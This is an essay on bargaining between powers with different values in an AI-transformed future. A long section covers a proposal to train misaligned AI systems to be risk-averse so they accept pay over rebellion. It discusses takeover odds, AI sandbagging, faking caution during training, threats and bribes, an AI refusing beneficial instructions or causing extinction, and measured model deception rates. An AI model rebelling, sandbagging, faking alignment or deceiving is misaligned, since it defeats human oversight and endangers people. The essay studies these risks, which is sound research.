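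The division of resources might also fail to reflect how easily each value could be satisfied. If people with satiable values had equal power over the AI's design, they might demand half the universe even though they needed far less. An AI that combined several moral views by majority vote could give the losing views nothing. A total utilitarian therefore has reason to care about both how much weight an AI would give utilitarianism and how it would settle conflicts between values.

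### Why linear valuers gain less from each other

Two linear valuers have no such difference in appetite to trade on. If their aims differ, they mainly have to look for uses of resources that serve both, such as the society that combines bliss with wisdom. But as Forethought points out, even if two people each owned a galaxy and both galaxies achieved 99.999% of the possible value on both views, each person would only double what they had. A hundredfold gain would require a single use of resources that was nearly ideal for a hundred value systems, which probably does not exist.

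People with similar views may gain the least from trading with each other. Forethought argues that if two groups want to fill the universe with worship of different gods, either could probably trade more profitably with someone who cares about the environment than with the other group. The same could be true of two total utilitarians who agree on almost all of ethics but disagree about which experiences are best, because each wants to use every galaxy for something different.

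Linear valuers can also trade across possible worlds, buying resources that they will receive only if those resources turn out to be especially valuable. Forethought gives the example of Ava, who thinks there is a 10% chance that a totalist view of ethics, such as total utilitarianism, is correct. If it is, each unit of resources does 100 times as much good. Ben values resources equally either way, and both start with 50 units whatever the truth about ethics. Ben sells Ava all the units he would hold if totalism is correct, in return for 6 of the units she would hold if it is not. The trade raises Ben's expected holdings from 50 to 50.4 units and Ava's expected impact from 545 to about 1,040.

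Ava cannot do much better with Ben as her only partner, because she has already bought everything he could sell her for that case. In a large market where few people share her priorities, she could sell all her claims on the other case too. If q is the probability of the high-stakes case and m is how many times more good each unit does in it, her expected impact is multiplied by

m / (qm + 1 − q).

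With Ava's numbers, this is about 9.2. As m increases, the result approaches but never exceeds 1/q, which is 10 here. Even if resources did 10¹⁰⁰ times as much good in the high-stakes case, Ava could multiply her expected impact by at most 10, because at a fair price she can buy claims to only ten times her original resources if they pay out one time in ten. Two equally wealthy powers can at most roughly double their influence in this way, however strongly one of them feels about the high-stakes case.

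### Moral public goods

Linear valuers can gain much more from trade if there are many of them and they share a secondary aim. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Everyone who wants it benefits from it, whether or not they helped pay for it. Forethought traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman and the name to Paul Christiano.

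In its main example, a million people own a galaxy each. They can fill their galaxies with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everyone values. Each person values both linearly, but values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of civilisations. Acting alone, each person chooses the simulations and gets a value of 1. If they all agree to create civilisations, there are a million galaxies that each person values at a thousandth, for a total value of 1,000 per person.

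This works because each person's contribution brings contributions from everyone else. They only need to find a use of resources that everybody values a little, rather than one that is nearly ideal on a million different views, and the gain grows with the number of people taking part. The agreement is worthwhile whenever that number exceeds the ratio of how much people value their private aim to how much they value the shared one.

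Two rivals gain by pursuing a shared aim only if each values it more than half as much as its own, and the most they can gain is again a doubling. Shared aims therefore make a contest between two linear powers much easier to settle only if the powers already agree on a lot. Forethought argues for distributing power widely, partly because many owners with a weak common interest could gain far more by cooperating than two could.

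A second example shows why they might not cooperate. In it, ten billion people have $10,000 each and care about basic needs, simulations of themselves and flourishing civilisations. They get diminishing returns from spending on basic needs and linear returns from spending on the other two, but they value a dollar spent on their own simulations 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on civilisations.

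| Who controls the money | Basic needs | Self-simulations | Civilisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | almost $100 trillion | nothing |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | nothing |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | nothing | $99 trillion |

With this example's utility function, each person scores about 260 when they all act separately and about 505 when they act together. But someone who kept their $10,000 while everyone else contributed would score about 755. Everyone therefore has an incentive to let others pay, which economists call the free-rider problem.

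Voluntary contracts may not solve the free-rider problem. If a contract takes effect only when everyone signs, one refusal voids it. If it needs only 90% of people, each person can decline and hope that enough others sign. Forethought also considers that people might deliberately change their values to stop caring about the public good, so that nobody asks them to contribute. It concludes that taxation is currently the best approach, although a majority could then tax the minority to fund things the minority does not value.

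Forethought also discusses a more speculative solution, evidential cooperation in large worlds. Suppose that the universe, or a multiverse, contains huge numbers of agents who reason in similar ways. Evidential decision theory judges an act partly by what it indicates about the world, and choosing to fund a shared good indicates that the others will do the same. Free-riding no longer looks attractive, because it indicates that they are free-riding too. Even a single ruler of Earth would have a reason to contribute. The argument depends on a disputed theory of choice and on how closely the decisions of distant agents match one's own.

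More cooperation does not always increase spending on shared aims. Some people give a fixed fraction of their income to good causes however much good the money does, so cooperation that makes each dollar go further would not make them give more. If private wants are easy to satisfy, a single ruler may spend more on the shared good than a large population would, because each person in the population would satisfy their own wants first.

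People may also cooperate in the wrong group or for the wrong cause. A nationalist who values benefits to the nation 100 times as much as benefits to the world would do better to cooperate with a billion compatriots than with 10 billion people worldwide. A population might also agree to punish wrongdoers excessively, or to leave vast regions of space as nature reserves. A total utilitarian would see no value in the reserves and would rather people spent the resources on themselves.

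## AI systems trained to have diminishing returns to resources

Developers may be able to build AI systems that are easy to satisfy and therefore easier to bargain with. An AI system could turn out to be misaligned, meaning that it has goals its developers did not intend, and it could value resources linearly, for example because it wants to make as many paperclips as possible. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (June 2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill proposed that developers guard against this by training AI systems to have diminishing returns to money, computing power and other resources, whatever else the systems care about. Humans could then pay a misaligned system to cooperate.

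### The price of cooperation

Suppose that a paperclip maximiser has a 50% chance of seizing the universe if it rebels and gets nothing if it fails. If paperclips are proportional to resources, the smallest share it would accept instead of rebelling is half the universe, as for any linear valuer at even odds. Thornley and MacAskill point out that giving it more than half would devote most of the universe to paperclips and might help it seize the rest. The system might also doubt that humans would keep such a large promise, in which case they would have to offer more. If it thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will keep their promise, they must promise it 98% of the universe.

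Now give the system the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is its wealth in dollars. The curve has the same shape as the one for bounded moral value, but it describes what an AI system wants and levels off after a few hundred dollars. The price of cooperation follows in four steps:

1. Utility never exceeds 1, and the whole universe is worth almost exactly 1. A rebellion with a 50% chance of success is therefore worth 0.5.
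2. An offer of x dollars that the system thinks humans have a 51% chance of honouring is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)).
3. The offer is better than rebellion when e^(−0.01x) is less than 0.01/0.51, or 1/51.
4. Taking logarithms, x must be more than 100 × ln 51, or about $393.18.

Thornley and MacAskill round this up to $394. If p is the chance of a successful rebellion, q is the chance of payment and α is the number that was 0.01 above, the general condition is

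x > (1/α) × ln(q / (q − p)).

Making α 10,000 times smaller multiplies the price by 10,000, to about $3.93 million. (Thornley and MacAskill give $3.94 million because they scale up the rounded figure.) The table applies the formula to other beliefs.

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance of payment | Linear system needs | System with α = 0.01 needs | System with α = 0.000001 needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
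| 50% | 51% | 98% of the universe | $393 | $3.93 million |
| 50% | 75% | 67% | $110 | $1.10 million |
| 50% | 99% | 50.5% | $70 | $0.70 million |
| 90% | 99% | 91% | $240 | $2.40 million |
| 99% | 99.9% | 99.1% | $471 | $4.71 million |
| 99% | 95% | no offer is enough | no offer is enough | no offer is enough |

These sums are the present value of all future wages. If the system discounts future pay at 10% a year, $394 comes to about 10 cents a day and $3.94 million to about $1,000 a day. Both are probably much less than a day of superintelligent work would be worth. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying every running copy, in case copies do not care about each other's pay. They also recommend paying far more than the minimum, partly to allow for mistakes and partly because AI systems may deserve it.

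Too much caution would cause a different problem, because a system might prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of earning $394. The system cooperates if its coefficient of risk aversion, α, is 0.01, but steals if α is above about 0.07.

### Constant absolute risk aversion

The proposed function has constant absolute risk aversion, so the system's willingness to take a given gamble does not depend on its wealth. Adding the same amount of wealth to every outcome multiplies every e^(−αw) by the same factor, which does not change how the options rank.

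Under constant relative risk aversion, by contrast, what matters is the proportion of wealth at stake. Logarithmic utility is an example. A logarithmic system with less than $1,100 refuses a coin toss between losing $100 and gaining $110, but a richer one accepts, so wages would gradually make it bolder. A system with α at 0.01 refuses at any level of wealth. It will not risk more than about $69 on a coin toss, even to win the universe. Rabin's result made this kind of caution look absurd as an account of human choices, and Thornley and MacAskill agree that it describes people badly. They want it in AI systems because it makes a rebellion unattractive however large the prize. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so a large enough prize could always tempt a logarithmic system. (Some functions with constant relative risk aversion do have a limit, but they share the problem that wealth makes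 the system bolder.)

Rank-dependent rules such as Buchak's are even less suitable. A system with linear values that squares probabilities would still require a quarter of the universe to cooperate at even odds, down from half. These rules also violate the axioms of expected utility theory, so an agent that follows them can be exposed to a series of trades that is certain to lose it money. A sophisticated system might notice this and abandon its caution.

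An AI system might also reason that many gambles together are safer than one, as Samuelson's colleague did. Constant absolute risk aversion prevents this, because a system that refuses each of several independent gambles also refuses the whole set. The same holds when thousands of copies each face one gamble. Constant absolute risk aversion also makes training simpler, because developers can identify the correct choice without knowing how rich the system thinks it is.

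### Useful work from cautious systems

These systems would be cautious only with their own resources. Hedge funds already design bonuses so that traders who are careful with their own money take larger risks with the fund's. Thornley and MacAskill also deny that a system would work less hard as it got richer. People work less as they get rich because they dislike effort, and developers may be able to avoid giving AI systems that dislike.

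Pay could make a misaligned system more useful by removing its reason to underperform on purpose. Suppose that settling a conjecture useful for safety research would lower the system's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. A system that values resources linearly would require a payment of nearly 2% of the universe, but one with α at 0.01 would require only $1.99.

Paying AI systems for their work is harder when humans cannot easily check it. In the online discussion of Forethought's proposal, Steven Byrnes objected that if humans pay only for safety plans they accept, a system has a reason to tell them what they want to hear. Thornley replied that the system should get its basic wage whether or not humans accept its plan, plus a bonus if humans survive and later approve of its work. This gives the system a reason to do good work even if nobody can yet recognise it as good, provided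 that it expects humans to pay the bonus.

### Teaching caution

Some of the training methods that Thornley and MacAskill suggest are already common. Developers could describe a risk-averse character in the document that sets out how a model should behave, or train the model on hypothetical choices. The newer methods use real payments. In Resource Lottery Training, a system might choose between $4 for certain and an even chance of $10, and then spend its winnings, subject to safety checks. Training rewards the choice that fits the target function. With α at 0.01, that choice is the gamble, which is worth as much as a certain payment of about $4.88.

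Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning adds payments to ordinary training, in which a system learns from numerical rewards. Developers size the payments so that the payment for each unit of reward adds the same amount of utility. If each payment adds 0.1 and α is 0.01, the system earns $10.54 for the first unit, $11.78 for the second and $69.31 for the ninth. A system that learns to maximise its expected reward then also learns to maximise the expected utility of its money. A tenth unit would require an infinite payment, so developers have to cap the rewards.

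Paying an AI system in points would be cheaper than paying it in real resources, but the system could be risk-averse about points and still want paperclips without limit. Thornley and MacAskill conjecture that real resources avoid this problem. A rational, well-informed system that is risk-averse about everything resources can buy can't also place linear value on anything that resources would help it get.

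### How current models treat gambles

Ordinary training already affects models' attitudes to risk. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models in *AI as Decision-Maker* and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty makes them more risk-averse. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score lowers its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models with human subjects in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* and found that reasoning models and conversational models make risky choices differently. According to *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025), earlier studies suggest that language models may share some human habits, such as risk aversion, loss aversion, and giving some probabilities too much or too little weight.

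Developers can afford to train only on small gambles, so the caution an AI learns from them has to carry over to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained it on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered it hypothetical choices between a smaller, more likely prize and an astronomically larger, less likely one. The first option stands for cooperation and the second for rebellion.

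| Training on small gambles | Cooperation at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | about 2% |
| Worked examples of cautious choices | about 70% |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs | 39% |

The effect is large across 98 orders of magnitude, but even the best versions chose to rebel about a third of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method is not yet a reliable failsafe.

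Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, instead trained four models to act like a character described in writing, without showing them the format of the test. They also varied the test, for example by hiding the gamble inside a larger task. The best versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on example gambles. On the two Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better, and the larger Gemma model became too cautious whenever the choice was close. General ability hardly changed, but all four models came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly. Thornley and MacAskill had warned that training for caution could change a model's character in unexpected ways.

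All these choices involved imaginary prizes, and nobody can safely test a model with a real opportunity to take over the world. A misaligned system might also fake caution during training. In the discussion of the proposal, Ryan Greenblatt doubted that caution would carry over if a system were badly misaligned. Thornley and MacAskill replied that caution is a broad target, because even a paperclip maximiser is acceptable if it is cautious enough. They also think a system could learn caution before it can scheme, since an earlier experiment made GPT-4o choose cautiously with only 32 examples. This supports trying the method early in training, but experiments on models without hidden aims cannot show whether it works on models that have them.

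### Confident systems and doubtful promises

No payment works if a system thinks a successful rebellion is at least as likely as being paid. Thornley and MacAskill accept that this rules out deals with extremely powerful systems. They hope to make deals with earlier systems, which would have to consider that an apparent opportunity to rebel might be a test. Humans could pay those systems to reveal their aims and help align their successors.

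A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that such training would remove the warning that a failed rebellion gives, so the first attempt would come when nobody could stop it. MacAskill answered that a system paid to reveal its misalignment would provide a similar warning without the damage. Greenblatt thought people would take a failed takeover much more seriously than evidence from such a deal. Thornley suggested giving the system some money and telling it to donate the money to a particular charity, to see whether it disobeys. Anyone with access to the system could repeat this demonstration. Greenblatt still guessed that cautious systems would be better overall than risk-neutral ones.

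The scheme also requires the system to trust humans. Developers control almost everything a system sees, and many people will make it false offers. If it sees a 50% chance of a successful rebellion and only a 45% chance of being paid, even an offer of the whole universe won't dissuade it from rebelling. Thornley and MacAskill's main answer is to pay AI systems often and publicly, and to keep some channels of communication free of false offers. They also suggest charitable trusts and legal rights to own property and make contracts. Promises of small payments are easier to believe than a promise of half the universe, and developers can build a record of keeping them long before the stakes are high.

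### Threats and catastrophes

Outsiders will also find it hard to bribe a cautious system that trusts its developers more than it trusts them. If the system sees a 51% chance of getting $394 from its developers and at most a 50% chance that an outsider will pay, it will turn the outsider down even if offered the whole universe.

Threats are more worrying, because the utility function has an upper limit but no lower limit. Suppose a system wants blue paperclips and dislikes red ones just as strongly, and each dollar can make one blue paperclip or prevent one red one. With α at 0.01, 2,000 red paperclips have a utility of about −485 million. The system would give up a near-certain gain of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of that outcome.

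In the online discussion, Wei Dai asked what would happen if a hostile power threatened to make red paperclips unless the system helped it take over the world. Thornley replied that developers can watch the system more closely than an enemy can and could pay it extra for reporting threats, and that the threat might be a test. Wei Dai answered that even a tiny chance of the threat being carried out could be enough to make the system obey, if obeying lowered that chance, and that developers would presumably refuse to make equally terrible threats. Thornley suggested milder ones but was unsure whether they would be ethical. A system that cares only about its own money is less exposed to such threats, since it can't have less than nothing. But developers may not know what a misaligned system cares about, so they can't count on this.

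A system might also try to take over to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 20% chance of 2,000 red paperclips, which only a successful rebellion would prevent. A rebellion with a 50% chance of success lowers the risk to 10%. Cooperating leaves it at 20% but gives the system a 51% chance of being paid $394, which, under this utility function, it can use to reduce the harm by a factor of about 51. The chance of a catastrophe without the money to mitigate it is then 9.8%, and the system narrowly prefers to cooperate.

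### Linear aims on someone else's behalf

A total utilitarian might want an AI system that values every galaxy equally, which conflicts with this training. If the system cares only about human welfare, and welfare is proportional to resources, then a system that is cautious about resources will also be cautious about welfare. Thornley and MacAskill warn that such a system might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good because it slightly raised the risk of a hellish future. It might even try to cause human extinction to rule out something worse, as in Pettigrew's argument. They advise against giving constant absolute risk aversion to a system that maximises welfare without constraints, and recommend that the system put respecting laws, rules and instructions first.

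In the discussion of the proposal, Alex Mallen raised the related objection that a system wanting to solve alignment or coordinate a slowdown for its own moral reasons would have to take some risks to acquire resources. Thornley replied that caution is only a failsafe and that good values remain the main goal. During training, developers could tell the system which formula to use when choosing between gambles, so that an obedient system would use it because it was told to and keep its other values.

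A linear valuer could also hire a cautious system by offering it a lottery ticket with a $400 prize, where the chance of winning equals the share of the galaxies the system secures. Securing half the galaxies for certain and taking a 50% chance of securing them all would each give the system a 50% chance of the prize, so it would be indifferent between them, as its employer is. This works only while the system acts for pay. If it held total utilitarian values itself and applied the proposed curve to its own resources, it would give up a 50% chance of filling the universe with good lives for a 51% chance of $394.

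## How much value would survive a rival's victory

A linear valuer who loses the galaxies to a rival may still get much of what they wanted. For example, if the rival fills its galaxies with happy people, a total utilitarian who lost still gets most of the future's value. The survival calculations treated the rival's future as worthless. To include its value, let the overlap o be the value of a future run by the rival, as a fraction of the value of a future run by oneself, both judged by one's own values.

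Forethought's method for measuring the value of a future gives this fraction a concrete meaning. Suppose a power is indifferent between a certain victory for its rival and a gamble with a 30% chance of its own victory and a 70% chance of extinction. Its overlap with the rival is then 0.3.

### Adding overlap to the survival model

As before, p is the chance of winning, s is the guaranteed share, and x_r and x_s are the chances of extinction in a race and under a settlement. A power that settles now gets s from its own galaxies and (1 − s)o from its rival's. It prefers the settlement when

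(1 − x_s)(s + (1 − s)o) ≥ (1 − x_r)(p + (1 − p)o).

If both paths are equally safe, the survival terms cancel and the condition becomes (1 − o)(s − p) ≥ 0. For any overlap below 1, the power still demands a share of at least p. A power that thinks its rival's future would be 90% as good as its own, and that has a 60% chance of winning, still demands at least 60% of the galaxies. It has less at stake, though, because winning instead of losing adds only a tenth of the total value.

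Overlap changes the demand itself when racing is more dangerous. If R is (1 − x_r)/(1 − x_s), the reservation share is

Rp − (1 − R) × o/(1 − o).

The table uses the earlier case, with a 20% risk of extinction in a race, a 10% risk under a settlement and odds of 60 to 40.

| Overlap on both sides | Stronger side needs | Weaker side needs | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.3% | 35.6% | 11.1% |
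| 0.25 | 49.6% | 31.9% | 18.5% |
| 0.5 | 42.2% | 24.4% | 33.3% |
| 0.8 | 8.9% | nothing | 91.1% |
| 0.9 | nothing | nothing | everything |

As the overlap o rises, the stronger side's demand falls slowly at first and then steeply. It falls because extinction would destroy the good the rival would have done as well as the stronger side's own, while each galaxy taken from the rival adds only 1 − o of its value. Above an overlap of about 0.83, the stronger side would rather give up every galaxy than race.

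Overlap also makes overconfidence less harmful. If two powers each think they have a 60% chance of winning and see no value in each other's futures, they cannot agree in this case, but they can once each puts the overlap above about 0.23.

The two powers may rate the overlap differently. If the stronger power puts it at 0.8 and the weaker one at 0, the stronger needs only 9% of the galaxies to prefer a deal to a race, while the weaker needs 36%. If the weaker power knows this, it can push for almost everything, so the stronger has a reason to hide how highly it rates the overlap. Even so, a bad deal would do the stronger power little harm, since falling from 64% of the galaxies to 9% would lose it only 11% of the total value.

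A power that is unsure about the overlap can use its average estimate, as long as its own victory would be worth the same in every case. If it gives equal credence to overlaps of 0 and 0.8, its average estimate is 0.4 and its demand is 46%. Averaging the demands for each overlap, 53% and 9%, would wrongly give 31%.

### What most winners would want

One reason to expect high overlap is that people want similar things. Forethought observes that people with very different worldviews value health, wealth and autonomy, and that many moral disputes are disagreements about facts, such as what would happen if a country legalised euthanasia. Almost any human winner would presumably want some healthy, prosperous worlds.

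This agreement may not last. Health and wealth serve nearly every aim, but once everyone has enough of both, people have to decide what to use them for. Someone who wants to maximize pleasure and someone who wants to maximize the satisfaction of preferences both favour curing diseases today, but with advanced technology they would design very different lives. Social pressure also makes people's values look more alike than they are. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the US government, after its president reported a divine revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

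A rival's victory might preserve much of what the losing side values even if most of the winners never think about ethics. Greenblatt, in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a society where people holding 90% of the resources compete for status, while those holding the other 10% reflect on their moral views and want to do good on a vast scale. The first group might spend its money on land on Earth or the most attractive stars, so the second could buy most of the available computing power cheaply. If the losing side shares the second group's values, this future could achieve much of what it wants. The winners would have to allow such purchases, and enough people with those values would have to keep some wealth.

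*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* makes a more sweeping argument for high overlap. It argues that if only satisfied preferences matter, it makes no difference in itself whose preferences they are, so a future run by AI systems with strange goals could be about as good as one run by humans. The essay acknowledges that the argument is much weaker if human control makes future beings more likely to be conscious.

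The argument also assumes that winners would create valuable lives while pursuing other aims. Greenblatt expects the vast majority of value to come from people deliberately trying to create it, and only a tiny fraction of computation to go towards economic production. Forethought makes a similar point by comparing Alice, who wants to own as many books as possible, with Bob, who buys books because he wants to be well read. Alice will end up with far more books than Bob.

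### Why a near miss may be worth little

The main argument for low overlap, made by Moorhouse and MacAskill in *No Easy Eutopia*, is that value per unit of resources probably has a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few members far exceed the rest, as the largest fortunes and cities do. The best uses of a star system would then be worth far more than almost any other use, including most uses that look good. A rival that missed them would lose most of the value its galaxies could produce, even if it meant well.

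There is little direct evidence. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, but they think he was exaggerating. They also cite a preliminary survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. They argue more broadly that human brains are all alike, so nobody knows what very different minds could experience.

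They add that even someone who is unsure about the shape of the distribution should expect fat tails. This step depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose a power thinks there is a 90% chance that its rival's use of resources would be as good as its own, and a 10% chance that its own would be 100 times better. If it fixes the value of its own use at 1, the rival's is worth 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01 on average, or about 0.9. If it fixes the rival's use at 1, its own is worth 0.9 + 0.1 × 100, or 10.9, so the overlap is only 1/10.9, or about 0.09. In the worked case, the power would surrender rather than race under the first method, and would demand 52% under the second. Choosing between these units is another version of the problem of comparing stakes across moral views.

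In a second model from the essay, a single flaw could ruin an otherwise good future. Value is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety, each scored between 0 and 1. A future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors has an average score of 0.78 but a product of only 0.02. If five factors are scored at random, one future in a thousand exceeds about 0.48, while the median future scores about 0.009, roughly a fiftieth as much.

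A human rival, however, shares a history, a biology and many opinions with the power judging it, so its scores on these factors should be correlated with those of the power's own future. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that this similarity is enough to preserve much value. A common argument about AI holds that a system which optimises hard for slightly wrong goals will produce almost nothing of value, and Carlsmith asks why the same would not apply to other people. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect happiness might be "paperclippers" to each other, each filling the universe with something the other finds nearly worthless.

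Carlsmith presents this as a consequence of certain assumptions and does not endorse it. He thinks a great many humans, if they controlled the future, would make it far better than one full of paperclips. He also cites a reply by the researcher Katja Grace, who points out that a human face is fragile too, because removing the nose ruins it. Yet AI systems trained to generate faces almost never leave out the nose. Small differences in values are disastrous only if they are of a particular kind, and rivals brought up among other humans may rarely differ in that way.

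A narrow target also does not by itself imply low overlap, because overlap compares the rival's future with the one a power would actually create, which may be far from the best possible. MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, given survival, at 5% to 10% of what it could be (Forethought). Suppose a total utilitarian expects a future led by their own side to achieve 6% of the possible value and one led by the rival to achieve 4%. The overlap is then two thirds, and with a 60% chance of winning in the worked case, they would settle for 31%. A narrow target implies low overlap only for someone confident that their own side would hit it.

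A future can achieve a small fraction of the possible value without being bleak, as the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out. Our own world might achieve only a tiny fraction of the possible value even without its harm and pain.

### Whether reflection would bring rivals together

Rivals who disagree now might agree after thinking for much longer. Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, and might answer questions that humans can't. Bostrom once compared the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy. If everyone reaches the same conclusions and acts on them, it hardly matters who wins. Moorhouse and MacAskill report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what is best and achieving it.

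They disagree, and their argument takes the form of a dilemma about the nature of ethics:

- If moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks, reflective people are more likely to agree about them. But the truth might seem so alien that nobody wants to act on it, and people who suspect this may prefer not to find out.
- If there are no such truths, people have less to give up when they follow their considered values, but nothing pulls those values towards a single point. Even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

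One argument holds that present agreement is a poor guide to future agreement. Two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles. If each person's views drift at random, the average distance between two people's views grows with the square root of time. But this model assumes that no argument pulls people together, which is the point in dispute, so it can't settle whether views will converge. Even a weak steady pull towards the same view would eventually stop the distance from growing.

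Greenblatt is more hopeful about morally thoughtful humans, whom he expects to converge substantially towards views like his own. He expects notably less convergence between himself and AI systems. But he guesses that even when two parties both want to create good experiences, one could easily get 100 times less value from a unit of computation if it is used according to the other's idea of what is good. That is an overlap of 0.01, which lowers the stronger side's demand in the worked case by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

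A winner might also refuse to reflect. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their worldview and ask them how to put it into practice, and a government with superintelligent advisers could do the same. Moorhouse and MacAskill give a more sympathetic example. Someone choosing a birthday present for their partner may suspect that years of ethical reflection would convince them to spend the money on strangers instead, but buy the present anyway.

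### An American or a Chinese future

The debate over whether the United States or China should lead in AI is partly about how much the two sides' values overlap. The investor Marc Andreessen put the overlap very low, writing that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance" (quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*). Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes the argument that the more someone expects from AI, the more they should want the free world to get it first.

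Others are less sure. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a post from June 2026, expects the United States to stay ahead but concludes that a Chinese victory "wouldn't be much worse". An online discussion from 2025, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, began with a similar doubt from someone who is a citizen of neither country. (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party and USG for the US government.)

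The case against China is clearest on liberty. Participants in the 2025 discussion pointed to the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, the crackdown in Hong Kong and the censorship of sources such as Wikipedia. One participant answered that an equal distribution of wealth matters far more than free speech, and that China seems more likely to provide it. Another replied that Xi Jinping, China's leader, has spoken against "welfarism" and has been reluctant to help consumers during downturns. In the June 2026 post, a citizen of a US ally doubts that an American winner would share its wealth fairly either, given how unequally the US distributes wealth now, but still slightly prefers an American victory on these grounds.

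Supporters of the American side can say that its political system helps moral progress because it allows changes of direction. One participant argued that elections every few years would let Americans respond to the upheaval AI causes before anyone locks in the long-term future, and noted that the most detailed discussion of AI's long-term dangers is in the West. This could matter a great deal to someone who thinks the best futures depend on ideas that nobody has had yet.

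Forethought gives two reasons for caution about such arguments. First, people raised with modern Western values will see the history that produced those values as progress, and if China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic. Second, much past progress came from groups that campaigned for themselves. Chickens cannot do this, and humans kill about 200 million of them every day. Digital minds could be equally unable to campaign if their designers made them never complain. A country's record on its own citizens' rights may therefore be a poor guide to how it would treat the beings who could make up most of a cosmic population.

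Concentrated power is a danger on both sides. China has weaker courts, no free press and one dominant party. But some commenters on the June 2026 post argued that an American government with a decisive advantage could entrench whoever held office, and the post's author expects Washington to take control of the leading laboratories before they build superintelligence. According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, this matters for overlap because if only a few people hold power, there is less chance that any of them has the right values and can bargain for those values.

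A rival could therefore be worse as a sole winner than as one party to a settlement. Suppose its galaxies would be worth half as much as one's own under a settlement that kept several groups in power, but only 0.3 times as much after it won outright. In the worked case, the stronger side's demand would fall from 42% to 28%.

Arguments about safety bear more on the chance of extinction than on the overlap, and people often confuse the two. In the 2025 discussion, several participants thought that China had far fewer researchers working on the control of superintelligent AI and that a secretive state would hide early accidents. The June 2026 post agrees that American laboratories take more care over safety but argues that a party obsessed with keeping power has a strong motive to prevent any AI from taking it. China has refused advanced American chips and publicized court rulings that protect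 workers from replacement by AI, which the post takes as signs that Beijing will put other goals ahead of speed. The post also finds no evidence that training models to censor makes them better liars. In one comparison, the Chinese model GLM-5 behaved deceptively in 14.5% of cases, while two open models from OpenAI did so in about 47% and 59%.

The belief that a rival is careless is usually used to argue for beating it, but in a model with overlap it also supports making a deal. Suppose the overlap is 0.5 and the stronger side's own victory carries a 20% risk of extinction. The stronger side demands a 42% share if the rival's victory carries the same risk, but only 33% if the rival's victory carries a 40% risk, because losing is then worse and the race as a whole is worth less. This holds only if the settlement would restrain the rival enough to keep the risk under the settlement at 10%.

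A linear valuer cares about liberty on Earth but thinks most of the value lies in distant galaxies, so many of these arguments concern only a small part of what is at stake for them. They need to know which winner is more likely to leave those galaxies to people who would use them well. An open society has an advantage because people can hold unusual moral views in it and still acquire resources. We can only guess how large this advantage is, and a total utilitarian could reasonably think that neither government would do much good with the galaxies by utilitarian standards.

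### From low overlap to seeking power

If someone believes that the future nearly anyone else would create is worth almost nothing by their own values, the obvious response is to seek as much power as possible. Carlsmith follows this reasoning to an absurd conclusion. The person must become dictator because other people's values differ from theirs. But their own values might change if they read a book or fall in love, so the only safe dictator is the person they are at this exact moment. Carlsmith thinks the problem lies partly in imagining a single agent with total control. People already live with others whose values they would not trust with that much power, and they rely on checks and balances to avoid finding out what those others would do with it.

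Moorhouse and MacAskill reply with a calculation. They compare a scenario in which reflective beings with different starting points almost never converge with one in which a fairly high proportion of humans, aliens and AI systems do. (They consider the popular middle position, that humans converge with each other but not with AI systems, less plausible, because shared human preferences are too vague to pick out such a narrow target.)

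Suppose first that people's values don't converge. You hold a billionth of the world's power, and the future is on course to achieve a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you held all the power. If you spend your life seeking power and multiply your influence by 100, the future achieves a millionth of that value instead, a gain of about one part in a million.

Now suppose that convergence is broad, humanity has an 80% chance of survival, and a surviving civilisation achieves 10% of the possible value on average. Raising the chance of survival by one part in 100,000 adds 0.00001 × 0.1, also one part in a million. Raising the expected quality of the future by slightly more than one part in a million adds about the same value. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a dedicated person can do better than that, so work that benefits everyone has more impact in the second scenario than seeking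 power has in the first.

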